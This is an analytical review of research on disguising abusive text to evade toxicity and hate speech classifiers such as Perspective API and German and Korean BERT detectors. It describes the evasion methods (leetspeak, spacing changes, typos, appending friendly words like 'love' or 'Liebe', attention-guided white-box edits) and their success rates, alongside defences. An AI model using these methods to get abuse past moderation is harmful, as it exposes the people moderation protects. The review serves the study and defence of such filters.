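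| Test | Flagged at 0.4 | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, hand-altered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018, hand-altered | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 2018, "love" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022, "love", English | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 2022, "love", German | 7 | 5 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught none of the nine attacked English sentences in 2018 and seven in 2022. Two of those seven scored exactly 0.50, so a website that flagged only scores above 0.5 would have caught five. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught none of the nine in either year.

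Both counts are correct, but which one matters depends on how a site uses the scores. A newspaper that sends every comment scoring above 0.5 to a moderator would have seen a large improvement, while a forum that automatically deletes comments scoring 0.7 or higher would have seen none. The forum would even have done slightly worse on ordinary text, because the score for "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 0.88 in 2018 to 0.64 in 2022.

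The forum could respond to the lower scores by lowering its threshold. Reducing the threshold from 0.7 in proportion to the fall in the original scores would bring it to about 0.6, and three of the nine attacked sentences would then reach it, one of them only just. To choose a threshold that kept its false positive rate the same as before, the forum would also need to test harmless comments.

### The German translations

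Wunderlin translated the sentences as closely as possible and added "Liebe", the German for "love".

| German version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "Liebe" attack | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The mean score under attack is the same as in English, which Wunderlin took as evidence that the German model was not simply less advanced. However, the German sentences had higher scores before the attack, so their scores fell more, by 0.38 points on average compared with 0.28 in English. Part of this gap is due to sentence 1, without which the average German drop is 0.32.

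The German scores also vary much more than the English ones, although the means match. After the attack, the English scores all lie within 0.28 points of one another, while the German ones range from 0.03 for sentence 1 to 0.94 for sentence 4, which scored slightly higher than before the attack. Someone testing the German service with only two or three sentences could have concluded that it was immune to the attack or had no defence against it.

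This series has no German score from before 2022, so the translations allow a comparison of the two languages in that year but don't show whether the German service had improved.

### How far nine sentences can go

The nine sentences are not very varied. Four contain "idiot" or "idiots" and three contain "stupid", so a model that learned to recognise disguised forms of those two words would do well on most of the test. All nine were demonstration examples on Jigsaw's own website. They are blunt insults that Perspective rated as highly toxic when spelled normally, and the results might have been different for less obvious abuse.

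It is also unclear which model Wunderlin tested. In 2022 Jigsaw was introducing a new model that processed text differently. The thesis reports that some newly added languages already used it, while languages offered earlier still used the old model, about which Jigsaw had published little. If so, the English improvement came from unannounced updates to the old model, and the 2022 scores don't measure the new one. *Critical Perspectives* (2023), a study of Perspective's weaknesses, likewise treats the attacks of 2017 and 2018 as tests of a former version.

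### A claim that nothing had changed

Alexiou and Mertoguno (2023) conclude in *Not-in-Perspective* that the service had not significantly improved since 2017, a much less favourable finding than Wunderlin's. Although the paper appeared online in February 2026, they presented it at a conference in Volos, Greece, in July 2023, and its reference list includes web pages they had consulted in April 2022. Their scores are therefore about as old as Wunderlin's and don't assess the current service.

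They also tested for false alarms. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues had made a second set of altered sentences by inserting "not" before the insults, as in "you're not an idiot". Perspective still scored these sentences between 0.65 and 0.84, with a mean of 0.76, although most of them were no longer insulting.

Alexiou and Mertoguno retested the negated sentences but not the misspelled ones. They report that sentence 1 received a toxicity score of 0.80, up from 0.73 in 2017. They then built two larger sets of 382 and 418 comments by finding the words that raised Perspective's score and putting "not" in front of them. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective rated only 0.3% of these comments as non-toxic.

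That percentage overstates the problem, because some of the comments contained other abusive words that the method had left unchanged, and Perspective was right to call those comments toxic. But it is good evidence that Perspective still handled negation badly. It does not directly measure performance on altered spelling, so it does not contradict Wunderlin's result. Improving one ability could even worsen the other, since a model that gives high toxicity scores to anything resembling "idiot" will detect more misspelled insults but will also flag "not an idiot" more often.

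Their paper also contains scores for the nine original sentences, with contractions such as "it's" written out. The mean score was 0.93, close to the 0.94 of 2018 and well above Wunderlin's 0.81. The small changes in wording may have had some effect, but the size of the gap with Wunderlin's result suggests that the two tests reached different versions of the service, perhaps only months apart. They also trained two neural classifiers for comparison, one of them based on BERT. At a threshold of 0.5, each classifier missed four of the nine sentences in their normal spelling, while Perspective caught all nine.

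### Other errors, and the end of the service

Jiang and Vosoughi repeated an older test for another kind of error, high scores for harmless statements about identity. In August 2017, Perspective had given "I am a man" a score of 0.20 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. When they queried the service again around 2020, they found clear improvement on such phrases but similar mistakes elsewhere. A startled question about a spider web scored 0.91 because it contained a swear word, while tweets that attacked immigrants in polite language scored below 0.5.

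The same thing may have happened with spelling. In both cases Perspective did better on examples that critics had published but still misjudged related texts. The service may have improved mainly where people had already complained, and if so, any test that reuses published examples would overstate the improvement.

Settling the question would require testing Perspective on new sentences, including harmless ones. Jigsaw is closing the tool and stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026, so only those who already have access can run such a test, until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement.

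Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can keep studying the service after it closes. The collection covers only those texts as they stand, and any further test of this kind would need scores for new misspellings.

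## What did a 2022 repeat of the attacks on German models find?

In the main experiment of the thesis, Wunderlin attacked two German hate speech detectors with alterations from the 2018 study, using code from Gröndahl and colleagues where possible. Neither detector found any hateful texts written in leetspeak or with a space after every letter. The other results are harder to interpret because both detectors were poor at finding hate speech even in normal spelling.

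### Three datasets and two detectors

Wunderlin took 850 texts from each of three datasets. HASOC 2019 consists of Twitter and Facebook posts, mostly about politics. DeTox contains tweets from the first half of 2021, when the pandemic and the German election were common topics. RP-Crowd contains reader comments from the website of the newspaper *Rheinische Post*. Of the 2,550 texts, 213 were hateful: 41 from HASOC, 133 from DeTox and 39 from RP-Crowd. RP-Crowd has no label for hate speech, so Wunderlin counted a comment as hateful if at least two of its five raters had called it racist or sexist.

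One of the detectors was Perspective. Wunderlin used its "identity attack" score, which measures something closer to hate speech than the toxicity score does, and set the threshold at 0.65 after comparing thresholds on these same texts. Choosing the threshold this way makes the clean scores slightly better than they would be on new texts.

Saha, Mathew and colleagues (2019) built the other detector, described in *HateMonitors*, for a competition that used the HASOC data. The detector converts text to lower case and replaces numbers with the word "number". Two pretrained networks, a multilingual BERT and a sentence encoder called LASER, then each convert the whole text into a list of numbers. A series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, uses both lists to label the text as hateful, offensive, profane or none of these.

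The training data for HateMonitors included only 111 hateful German posts. The model placed second in that German task of the competition with a hate-class F1 of only 0.04. In Wunderlin's test, it detected one of the 213 hateful texts, for an F1 of 0.009. Wunderlin therefore counted the label "offensive" as "hateful" too, which raised the model's F1 on the unaltered texts to 0.249.

Even this starting point was hard to reproduce. When Wunderlin reran the published code, BERT's numbers matched the originals exactly, but LASER's differed slightly for reasons Wunderlin could not find. The detector gave its competition results again when Wunderlin used the stored numbers from Saha and colleagues.

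### Scores under attack

The table gives hate-class F1 for all 2,550 texts together.

| Alteration | Perspective | HateMonitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.249 |
| Typos | 0.241 | 0.167 |
| Spaces inserted at random | 0.214 | 0.093 |
| Spaces removed | 0.165 | 0.017 |
| Spaces removed, "Liebe" added | 0.128 | 0 |
| Leetspeak | 0 | 0 |
| Space after every letter | 0 | 0 |

Wunderlin altered the harmless texts as well as the hateful ones, so false alarms can also lower these scores. For HateMonitors, we can separate false alarms from missed hateful texts because the thesis reports how many texts the model flagged each time. The number of hateful texts among those flagged is F1 × (flagged texts + 213) / 2. The last column shows how many hateful texts a random selection of the same size would contain on average.

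| Alteration | Texts flagged | Hateful texts among them | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 454 | 83 | 38 |
| Typos | 649 | 72 | 54 |
| Spaces inserted at random | 215 | 20 | 18 |
| Spaces removed | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Spaces removed, "Liebe" added | 11 | 0 | 1 |

With typos added, HateMonitors caught only 11 fewer hateful texts but raised 206 more false alarms, which account for most of the fall in F1. Overall, the typos removed the flag from 262 texts and added one to 457 others. With randomly inserted spaces, HateMonitors did barely better than chance.

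Leetspeak may have been especially damaging to HateMonitors because its preprocessing replaces numbers. If that step also applies to digits inside words, it turns "1d10t" into "numberdnumbert", which is even further from the original word. Perspective's preprocessing is not public, so there is no similar explanation for its result. Perspective flagged 6 or 17 harmless leetspeak texts (the thesis gives both figures). Two of them contained "trump" and "lgbtq", which the leetspeak program had left unchanged, though Wunderlin found that neither word scored high by itself.

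### Perspective's fallback score

Removing the spaces raised many of Perspective's scores. More than 1,500 of the 2,550 texts scored 0.702169 regardless of their content, a default value just above the threshold. With at least 1,500 texts flagged, an F1 of 0.165 means that Perspective flagged at least 140 of the 213 hateful texts, along with more than half of the harmless ones. Removing the spaces was therefore a poor way to hide hate speech from Perspective, even though F1 fell by half. Its main effect would have been to give moderators many false alarms.

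When the program also added the single word "Liebe", about 1,600 scores fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points and the cluster moved to 0.070573, reversing the label on most of the texts.

Wunderlin explains this as Gröndahl and colleagues explained the "love" attack, by saying that the friendly word outweighs the model's association of unknown words with hate. But 1,155 of the leetspeak texts and 1,655 of the texts with a space after every letter also scored exactly 0.070573 without the addition of "Liebe", so the word's friendly meaning may have had little effect. Perhaps the model gave 0.702 to any single unknown word and 0.071 to any longer text in which it recognised nothing hateful. If so, a neutral word such as "Tisch" (table) would have worked just as well, but nobody tested that.

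The fallback score also makes the result very sensitive to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.65, Perspective would have flagged none of the texts in the cluster, and removing the spaces would have looked like a highly successful evasion. F1 can also mislead. Adding "Liebe" to the newspaper comments raised Perspective's F1 from 0.109 to 0.164 because it removed so many false alarms.

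### How much of a comment has to change?

The programs altered words throughout each text, whereas people usually disguise only the offensive ones. To test whether this mattered, Wunderlin altered one newspaper comment to three different degrees. The comment was a mock definition of "gender" that raters had called both racist and sexist. Perspective's identity attack scores for it are given below.

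| Degree of alteration | Leetspeak | Typos | Inserted spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Light | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.966 |
| Medium | 0.609 | 0.680 | 0.865 |
| Heavy | 0.331 | 0.914 | 0.865 |

Light leetspeak, with one digit in each of two key words, barely changed the score. Medium leetspeak put five digits into three key words, and heavy leetspeak altered the whole comment. Wunderlin writes that only the heavy version fell below the threshold, but the medium version scored 0.609, which is also below the threshold of 0.65.

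The typo scores show how erratic results from a single example can be. The light and medium versions differ only in the word "Rasse" (race). Scrambling that word lowered the score by 0.28 points, but scrambling more of the comment reversed most of that drop. The test suggests that leetspeak has to alter more than a letter or two to get past Perspective, but one comment is not enough evidence to tell how much more.

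### What the low clean scores do to the conclusions

Wunderlin concludes that models have improved since 2018 but that very simple attacks still affect them strongly. The main experiment supports only the claim about attacks, because neither of these German detectors has a 2018 result to compare with. The claim of improvement depends on the nine-sentence retest.

The low clean scores also make the middle of the results table hard to interpret. A program that flagged every text would catch all 213 hateful ones and have an F1 of 0.154. Perspective's score of 0.165 without spaces is hardly better, but it had little room to fall from its 0.344 on normal spelling. Typos lowered HateMonitors' score by 0.08, which was more than half the gap between its original performance and chance. The zeros are easier to interpret because a detector that flags no hateful text has failed, whatever its clean score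 was.

Perspective's German identity attack score was also mediocre in another test, although its hate-class F1 there was much higher than 0.344. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) reports an F1 of 0.841 at a threshold of 0.5. Its sentences are short and clear-cut, and language experts wrote them to test particular abilities. About 70% of the sentences across its ten languages are hateful, and at that proportion, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.82. The macro-averaged scores, which give the harmless class equal weight, are much closer together, at 0.695 for these sentences and 0.601 for Wunderlin's texts.

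### An attack that uses the model's internals

Wunderlin's programs had no access to the internals of the models they attacked. In *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022) used a white-box attack, which does have this access. Their attack used attention scores, which determine how strongly a transformer draws on each token when it processes the others. It ranked the words of a text by these scores, then swapped, inserted or deleted letters in the highest-ranked words first to change the model's prediction.

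Khan and colleagues trained GBERT, a German version of BERT, separately on HASOC 2019 and on GermEval 2021, another German competition dataset, then attacked both resulting models. The character-level attack succeeded on 73.1% of the HASOC texts and 93.5% of the GermEval texts. An attack that inserted or replaced whole words succeeded on 8.5% of the HASOC texts and 60.3% of the GermEval texts. A stricter version of that attack, designed to preserve the meaning better, succeeded on 4.0% and 49.8%, respectively.

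An attacker with access to a model's internals can concentrate on the words that influence its output and leave the rest readable. An attacker without that access can get some of the same information by changing one word at a time and watching the score, much as Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano found toxic words by submitting them to Perspective one by one. Khan and colleagues ran their character-level attack only with the attention scores, so their results don't show how much the access helped.

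The classifiers were not strong even before the attacks. GBERT's accuracy was 69% on GermEval and 84% on HASOC, where 714 of the 850 test texts are harmless, so a program that labeled every text harmless would also score 84%. The reported success rate also combines harmless and abusive texts, so some of the successes may be harmless texts that the attack caused GBERT to flag, which would not help someone trying to hide abuse.

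Khan and colleagues then tried two defences against the character-level attack. One corrects the spelling before classification. They trained a network on a collection of English misspellings to place similarly spelled words close together, then replaced each unfamiliar word with its nearest neighbour in the training vocabulary if the two were similar enough. This cut the attack's success rate to 9.5% on HASOC and 5.3% on GermEval. But the method assumes that every correctly spelled word occurs in the training data. Many were missing from the HASOC training data, so the corrections made the texts worse.

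The other defence adds a third label, "abstain", and trains the classifier to give it to altered texts. The attack success rate fell to 1% on HASOC and 11.1% on GermEval. A website would need moderators to read the texts on which the classifier abstains. Sending someone's badly typed but harmless comment to a moderator does little harm if it happens rarely, but Khan and colleagues do not report how often the classifier abstained on unaltered texts.

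### Later German tests

Multilingual HateCheck includes German sentences with swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces, added spaces or leetspeak, and all of these sentences are hateful. Röttger and colleagues used them to test XTC, a multilingual transformer they had trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese but not German.

Two years later, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) used the same German sentences in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*. Goldzycher had supervised Wunderlin's thesis. They trained GELECTRA, a German transformer, to detect hate speech on data that included the three datasets from which Wunderlin had drawn test texts. They then added adversarial examples, such as sentences people wrote to fool the detector, and trained it again. The table shows the share of sentences each version classified correctly. The last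 two rows cover harmless sentences in normal spelling.

| Test | XTC | GELECTRA | GELECTRA, 800 translated examples added | GELECTRA, all adversarial examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 0.893 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.821 |
| Missing letters | 0.829 | 0.907 | 0.978 | 0.943 |
| Missing spaces | 0.806 | 0.884 | 0.955 | 0.923 |
| Added spaces | 0.858 | 0.477 | 0.877 | 0.703 |
| Leetspeak | 0.935 | 0.897 | 0.968 | 0.929 |
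| Neutral statements about groups | 0.679 | 0.357 | 0.043 | 0.943 |
| Positive statements about groups | 0.590 | 0.243 | 0.010 | 0.772 |

XTC and the original GELECTRA recognised about nine in ten leetspeak sentences, whereas Wunderlin's detectors recognised none. A likely reason is how much of each sentence was altered. In the examples Röttger and colleagues give, the change affects only one word or the boundary between two words, so the model still receives most of the sentence unaltered.

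Another possible reason is that a detector will pass a test of altered hate speech if it treats almost any mention of a minority as hate and the group's name is still readable. The version of GELECTRA with 800 added examples, translated from English and mostly hateful, did best on all five spelling tests, but it also flagged 96% of the neutral statements about minorities and 99% of the positive ones.

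The version with all the adversarial examples is more convincing. Its score for added spaces rose from 0.477 to 0.703, while its false alarms on harmless statements fell sharply. However, its score for swapped letters fell from 0.964 to 0.821. Goldzycher and colleagues tested no harmless sentences with altered spelling, so these results don't show whether the detector had come to treat strange spelling itself as a sign of hate.

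### Five kinds of model on the same Korean texts

*Don't be a Fool* (Yu, Choi and Kim, 2024), a Korean experiment, compares older and newer models more directly. It tested recurrent networks and transformers on the same offensive language data, with 30%, 60% or 90% of the words in a text altered.

Korean writing groups letters into blocks, one per syllable, so words can be disguised in ways that English spelling doesn't allow. Besides inserting spaces, symbols or meaningless letters, the programs copied a letter from one block into its neighbour or took a block apart. People can still read the result, but some of these changes make a Korean BERT's tokenizer replace the whole word with an unknown-word placeholder. Subword models are supposed to avoid this problem, and they mostly do for English spellings.

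The scores are macro-averaged F1, on which coin tossing would get 0.5 at most.

| Model | Original | 30% altered | 60% altered | 90% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| BiGRU (recurrent) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Multilingual transformer | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| BERT, pretrained on clean Korean | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| BERT, pretrained on online comments | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
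| DeBERTaV3 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

On the original texts, BERT pretrained on clean text was nine points ahead of the BiLSTM. When the programs altered 90% of the words, the two were level. The multilingual transformer started ahead of the BiLSTM and ended six points behind it. DeBERTaV3, the newest design, kept a small lead over the recurrent networks but fell behind the older BERT pretrained on online comments. Pretraining on messy text seems to have helped more than a newer design, although the two models may differ in other ways.

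Yu and colleagues also tried to make the BERT with clean pretraining more robust without training it on altered texts. A BERT classifier normally bases its decision on a summary of the text from its last layer. The researchers added the summary from the first layer, which stays closer to the individual tokens. The score on the most heavily altered texts rose from 0.62 to 0.65, with no loss on the originals. Taking the highest value across all layers instead lowered that score slightly.

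## Does a model resist better if it reads characters or bytes instead of words?

In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues found that altered spelling reduced performance much less in the two detectors that read character sequences than in the five that read words, although differences in training data may explain part of the gap. Many researchers soon switched to BERT and other transformers, which break unfamiliar words into fragments. This should preserve some of the advantage of reading characters, but only if the model has learned something useful about those fragments.

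### Why fragments lose the meaning

A subword model has a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each entry in its vocabulary. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to reflect the kinds of sentence the entry occurs in. The model receives only the entry's position in the vocabulary, not its spelling, so it has no direct way to tell that "idiot" and "idoit" contain the same letters.

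In the illustrative split used earlier, "idoit" becomes "ido" and "##it". The model may have learned the embedding of "ido" from words such as "idolise", and that of "##it" from the endings of many unrelated words. If the toy model, with its baseline of −2 and weight of 4 for "idiot", gives "ido" a weight of 0.3 and "##it" a weight of 0.1, then "You are an idoit" sums to −1.6 and scores 0.17, compared with 0.88 for the correct spelling. A word model that gives unknown words no weight would score it 0.12, so the fragments barely help.

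A transformer's layers combine neighbouring tokens, so it can learn that "ido" followed by "##it" is an insult if the pair occurs often enough in training. But another typo produces different fragments, and what the model learned from the first may not carry over. In *Charformer*, Tay, Tran and colleagues (2021) trace models' brittleness on rare or altered words to the usual algorithms for building vocabularies, which split words by frequency alone and ignore similarity of meaning.

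### Spelling out one word

One remedy is to give a word-level model extra information about letters. Mou, Ye and Lee (2020) did this for hate speech detection in *SWE2*, citing the 2018 result as their inspiration. They use "subword" to mean the letters and sounds of one chosen word, not subword tokens.

Their detector first picks the word with the strongest sentiment in a message. If no word stands out, it looks for one that closely resembles a term on a list of hateful words, and if that fails too, it picks a word at random. In "You are an idiot", it would presumably pick "idiot". One small network then processes the word's letters, and another processes its pronunciation. A dictionary supplies the pronunciation of known words, and a separate model predicts it for unknown ones. These predictions should help with misspellings that still sound right.

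The model handles the rest of the message more conventionally, using BERT to turn the other words into embeddings. One LSTM processes the text before the chosen word from left to right, and another processes the text after it from right to left, so both finish next to the word and can predict from context what belongs there.

Mou and colleagues used a collection of about 100,000 tweets, including 16,703 hateful ones, and tested the detector on a tenth of it. Their attack altered one word per message by swapping, deleting or substituting letters. They did not insert spaces, partly because doing so can make a message hard to read. They altered the same proportion of hateful and harmless messages and left the training data unchanged. For comparison, they also attacked the strongest of seven other detectors, a CNN+GRU model like those in the 2018 study. The table gives macro-averaged F1.

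| Share of messages altered | SWE2 | CNN+GRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.927 |
| Half | 0.934 | 0.887 |
| All | 0.902 | 0.783 |

With every message altered, SWE2 kept 95% of its original score and the CNN+GRU model kept 84%. Another experiment in the paper suggests that SWE2's letter and sound features are not the reason. Mou and colleagues removed both features, which left a detector with no direct information about the chosen word. It scored 0.923 both on unaltered messages and when half were altered.

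The letters and sounds added 0.030 to the score on normal spelling but only 0.011 under attack. If altering half the messages did not lower the reduced detector's score, altering all of them should lower it very little, to about 0.92, compared with 0.902 for the full version. Mou and colleagues do not report that score, but if this estimate is right, SWE2 would have scored higher under the heaviest attack by ignoring the altered word than by examining its letters.

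The detector relied mostly on the words around the key word, which were unusually informative in this dataset. Of the 83,515 harmless tweets, 72,457 were included because they contained no hateful keywords and had no negative sentiment score. A detector could separate many of them from hateful tweets by general tone, with or without the key word. The experiment also doesn't show how well a plain subword model would have resisted attack, because the BERT baseline was weaker than CNN+GRU on unaltered text and Mou and colleagues report no attack on it.

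### A tokenizer that learns with the model

A more radical remedy is to drop the fixed vocabulary and have the model read every word as bytes. *ByT5* (2021) describes such a model, closely related to mT5, a multilingual transformer that reads subword tokens. When artificial noise was added to the text, ByT5 held up better than mT5 across tasks and languages, even with kinds of noise absent from training. Because the two models are so similar, the difference in input is a likely reason. However, the tasks were general ones, such as answering questions, and did not include detecting abuse.

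A text is much longer in bytes than in words. "You are an idiot" is four words but 16 bytes. A transformer compares every position with every other, so the number of pairs rises from 16 to 256. According to *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025), heavy computation is a general drawback of models without a tokenizer.

Charformer reduces the computation needed to process bytes by combining them into larger pieces, and it learns during training which pieces are useful.

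1. The model looks up an embedding for each of the five bytes, in a table that needs only 256 rows. A filter then mixes in some information from neighbouring bytes.
2. It divides the sequence into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four, and averages the embeddings within each block. The blocks of two are "id", "io" and a leftover "t". The third letter therefore belongs to four blocks of different sizes: "i", "io", "idi" and "idio".
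3. A small function, also learned in training, gives each of those four blocks a score. If the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 1, the softmax function, which divides e^score by the sum of all four such terms, turns them into weights of 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20.
4. The model adds up the four block embeddings, each multiplied by its weight. The third letter is now represented by 7% "i", 20% "io", 53% "idi" and 20% "idio". The same happens at every other position.
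5. To shorten the sequence, the model averages neighbouring positions. Averaging them two at a time reduces a 16-byte comment to 8 positions and the number of pairs from 256 to 64. An ordinary transformer processes the result.

A conventional tokenizer splits text in one definite way, using rules its developers fixed before training. Charformer instead weights several possible splits, and training can adjust the weighting along with the rest of the model. If one letter of an insult changes, the blocks without that letter stay almost the same, and the model can always use the single bytes. An added or missing character causes more disruption because it shifts the boundaries of all later blocks, though the filter in the first step should reduce this effect.

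Without that filter, the averaging in the second step would also lose the order of letters within a block. Tay and colleagues found that applying the filter first was enough to distinguish blocks that contain the same letters in a different order.

On two public collections of online comments, Charformer correctly classified 83.0% of Civil Comments and 92.7% of Wikipedia comments, compared with 81.2% and 91.5% for T5, an English subword model. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness to unusual spelling, but the test used unaltered comments, so the gain could have other causes. A version of T5 that read plain bytes, without Charformer's blocks, did about as well, at 82.8% and 93.2%. On a standard sentiment test, the subword models scored slightly higher, at 92.7% against Charformer's 91.6%.

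### Google's comparison of four models

The most direct evidence comes from *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022). The team, from Jigsaw and Google Research, built a toxicity classifier on Charformer and compared it with three others on English comments whose letters a program had altered. The last column of the table gives each model's AUC on a separate set of unaltered English comments that websites had sent to Perspective.

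| Model | Input | Parameters | Pretraining text | AUC, unaltered English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Perspective | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0.974 |
| Custom multilingual BERT | Subword tokens | 235 million | Online comments | 0.982 |
| mT5-small | Subword tokens | 148 million | General web text | 0.969 |
| New model | Bytes | 102 million | Half comments, half web text | 0.977 |

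The team trained every model except the older Perspective on the same 38 million labelled comments. It did not train any of the new models specifically to handle disguised spelling, though real comments contain some misspellings.

The program gave each letter in Civil Comments a fixed chance of being replaced, from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points. It chose replacements at random from a list of characters and strings that people might still read as the original letter, and it could also drop vowels. At a rate of 10%, about 59% of five-letter words would stay unchanged. That falls to 17% at a rate of 30% and 3% at 50%, so at the highest rates a model can hardly rely on recognising whole words.

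All four models performed about equally well on the original comments, and all did worse as the rate rose. The byte-level model had the highest AUC at every rate above zero.

This design altered harmless comments as well as toxic ones, so a model could not raise its AUC simply by giving strange-looking text a high score. The repeated tests of Perspective on nine insults lacked this control. But even if a model has a high AUC, a website that flags only scores above 0.7 could miss most of the altered abuse.

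Also, most people trying to evade a filter don't alter letters everywhere. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) had used a more selective attack, in which a simple classifier identified 50,000 words associated with toxicity and a program altered only those. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not reproduce a realistic mix of evasions. They wanted a controlled and difficult comparison.

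It is unclear how much of the byte-level model's lead comes from reading bytes, because the four models also differed in their pretraining data. The byte-level model's data included a private collection of 4.6 billion messages and comments, some of which Perspective had processed, whereas mT5-small was pretrained only on general web text. The Korean experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that this difference matters, since a BERT pretrained on online comments withstood altered spelling better than one pretrained on clean text.

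Familiarity with comments can't fully explain the byte-level model's lead, because the custom BERT was trained on the same kind of comments, with a 200,000-entry vocabulary built from them, and still did worse on altered text. Reading bytes probably accounts for a good part of the lead, but the experiment doesn't measure how much, because the BERT also had a different architecture and pretraining method.

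Google's team was testing its own product and wrote the list of replacements itself. It also left out mT5-base, the larger subword model it used in other experiments. That model averaged 0.906 across twelve languages on unaltered comments, close to the new model's 0.910 and well above mT5-small's 0.878, so it might have been a stronger baseline on altered text too.

The byte-level model led only on unusual input. On unaltered English comments, the custom BERT did slightly better, and on a collection of tweets about women and immigrants, mT5-small had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.539, against 0.533 for the byte-level model.

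### After training on altered text

Lees and colleagues then trained the byte-level model and mT5-small further on Civil Comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The byte-level model's AUC returned to 0.860, which they describe as a full recovery. mT5-small's AUC reached 0.845, which is 0.021 below its score on unaltered comments before this training.

This leaves a gap of only 0.015 between them. The subword model's fragments became informative once they appeared often enough in training, as expected from the earlier account of "ido" and "##it". When developers know about an alteration and can imitate it, including it in the training data seems to matter more than the choice between bytes and subword tokens.

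The recovery may have come partly from greater familiarity with Civil Comments. Neither model had previously learned to classify comments from that website, so the extra training exposed them to its comments and labels as well as to the altered spelling. Training a second pair of models on unaltered Civil Comments would have shown how much each contributed.

The gap was larger on a test with emojis. After further training on examples of hate expressed with emojis, the byte-level model had an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.896 for mT5-small. Lees and colleagues suggest that the learned tokenizer can adapt to emojis during such training. An ordinary tokenizer keeps splitting text the same way, so training can change only the embeddings of the resulting pieces.

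### Who received the byte-level model?

Jigsaw deployed the new model on 9 December 2021 for ten languages that Perspective had not offered before, including Arabic, Chinese, Dutch and Korean. English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish kept their older models. The published results for altered spelling come from a smaller model than the one Jigsaw deployed (102 million parameters instead of 268 million), and from a language in which Perspective's standard toxicity score still used the older system.

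English-speaking customers could ask for the new model's score under an "experimental" label, and Jigsaw planned to move the remaining languages to the new model eventually. It is unclear whether it did so for English. Perspective API's website describes the Charformer model as one "that is used in PerspectiveAPI" but does not list the languages it is used for.

English scores did change around that time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* includes a retest of a method for making language models less toxic. In early 2023, a few months after the method's results were published, the researchers sent the same texts to Perspective again. The highest toxicity score among the 25 texts generated for each prompt, averaged across prompts, had fallen from 0.332 to 0.236. They found no announcement explaining the drop. A move to the byte-level model could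 have caused it, but so could retraining the old one.

*NoisyHate* (2023) tested Perspective and leading language models on misspellings that people had actually written online, which is more realistic than random replacement, and concluded that the models still had room for improvement. But because it is unclear which model Perspective was using for English, the result can't be counted for or against byte-level input.

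No outside team appears to have published a test that compares byte-level and subword detectors on altered abusive text while keeping their training the same. ByT5 and mT5 would be natural candidates. Both would need to be trained on the same labelled comments and tested on altered harmless comments as well as altered abuse.

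## Do large language models and current moderation services resist altered spelling better?

Most large language models read subword tokens, as BERT does, so if they recognise "1d10t" more reliably than older detectors, the reason is probably their size and training. Researchers and companies use them to detect hate speech in two ways. In zero-shot classification, they describe hate speech in a prompt and ask a general-purpose model to label a text without showing it any labelled examples. Alternatively, they train a language model specifically to check text, as Meta did with Llama Guard 2, which answers "safe" or "unsafe". Companies such as OpenAI and Amazon also sell or give away moderation services that work like Perspective. These companies often keep the design secret, so outsiders may not know what kind of model produces a score.

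### Why a language model might recognise a disguised word

Large language models learn to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it carelessly typed. That text probably includes "1d10t" often enough for the models to learn what its fragments mean together. Pretraining on messy online comments helped the Korean BERT that Yu and colleagues tested, and large language models are trained on far more text of that kind.

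The surrounding words also help. Suppose that, based on the rest of a comment, the odds that a word is an insult are 1 to 4, and that people disguise insults 20 times as often as harmless words. By Bayes' rule, seeing that the word is disguised raises the odds to 20 to 4, a probability of 83%, even if we can't tell what the word is. But the same reasoning would flag "You are an art1st", and a test that alters only abusive comments would not reveal this error.

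A general-purpose model can also write out the normal spelling before it outputs a label, if the prompt allows it. Llama Guard 2 cannot do this, because its verdict is the first token it produces. Context becomes less useful as an attacker alters more words.

### HateCheck's five spelling tests

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 3,728 short English texts for testing hate speech detectors. The texts fall into 29 groups, each testing one ability. Five groups, 760 texts in total, contain hate speech with swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces, spaces between the letters of a word, or leetspeak. The published examples are as lightly altered as those in the later German version.

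Five people judged each text. At least four of them agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the texts, and the team removed the rest. This is evidence that people still understood the altered texts, which Gröndahl and colleagues did not check in their 2018 study.

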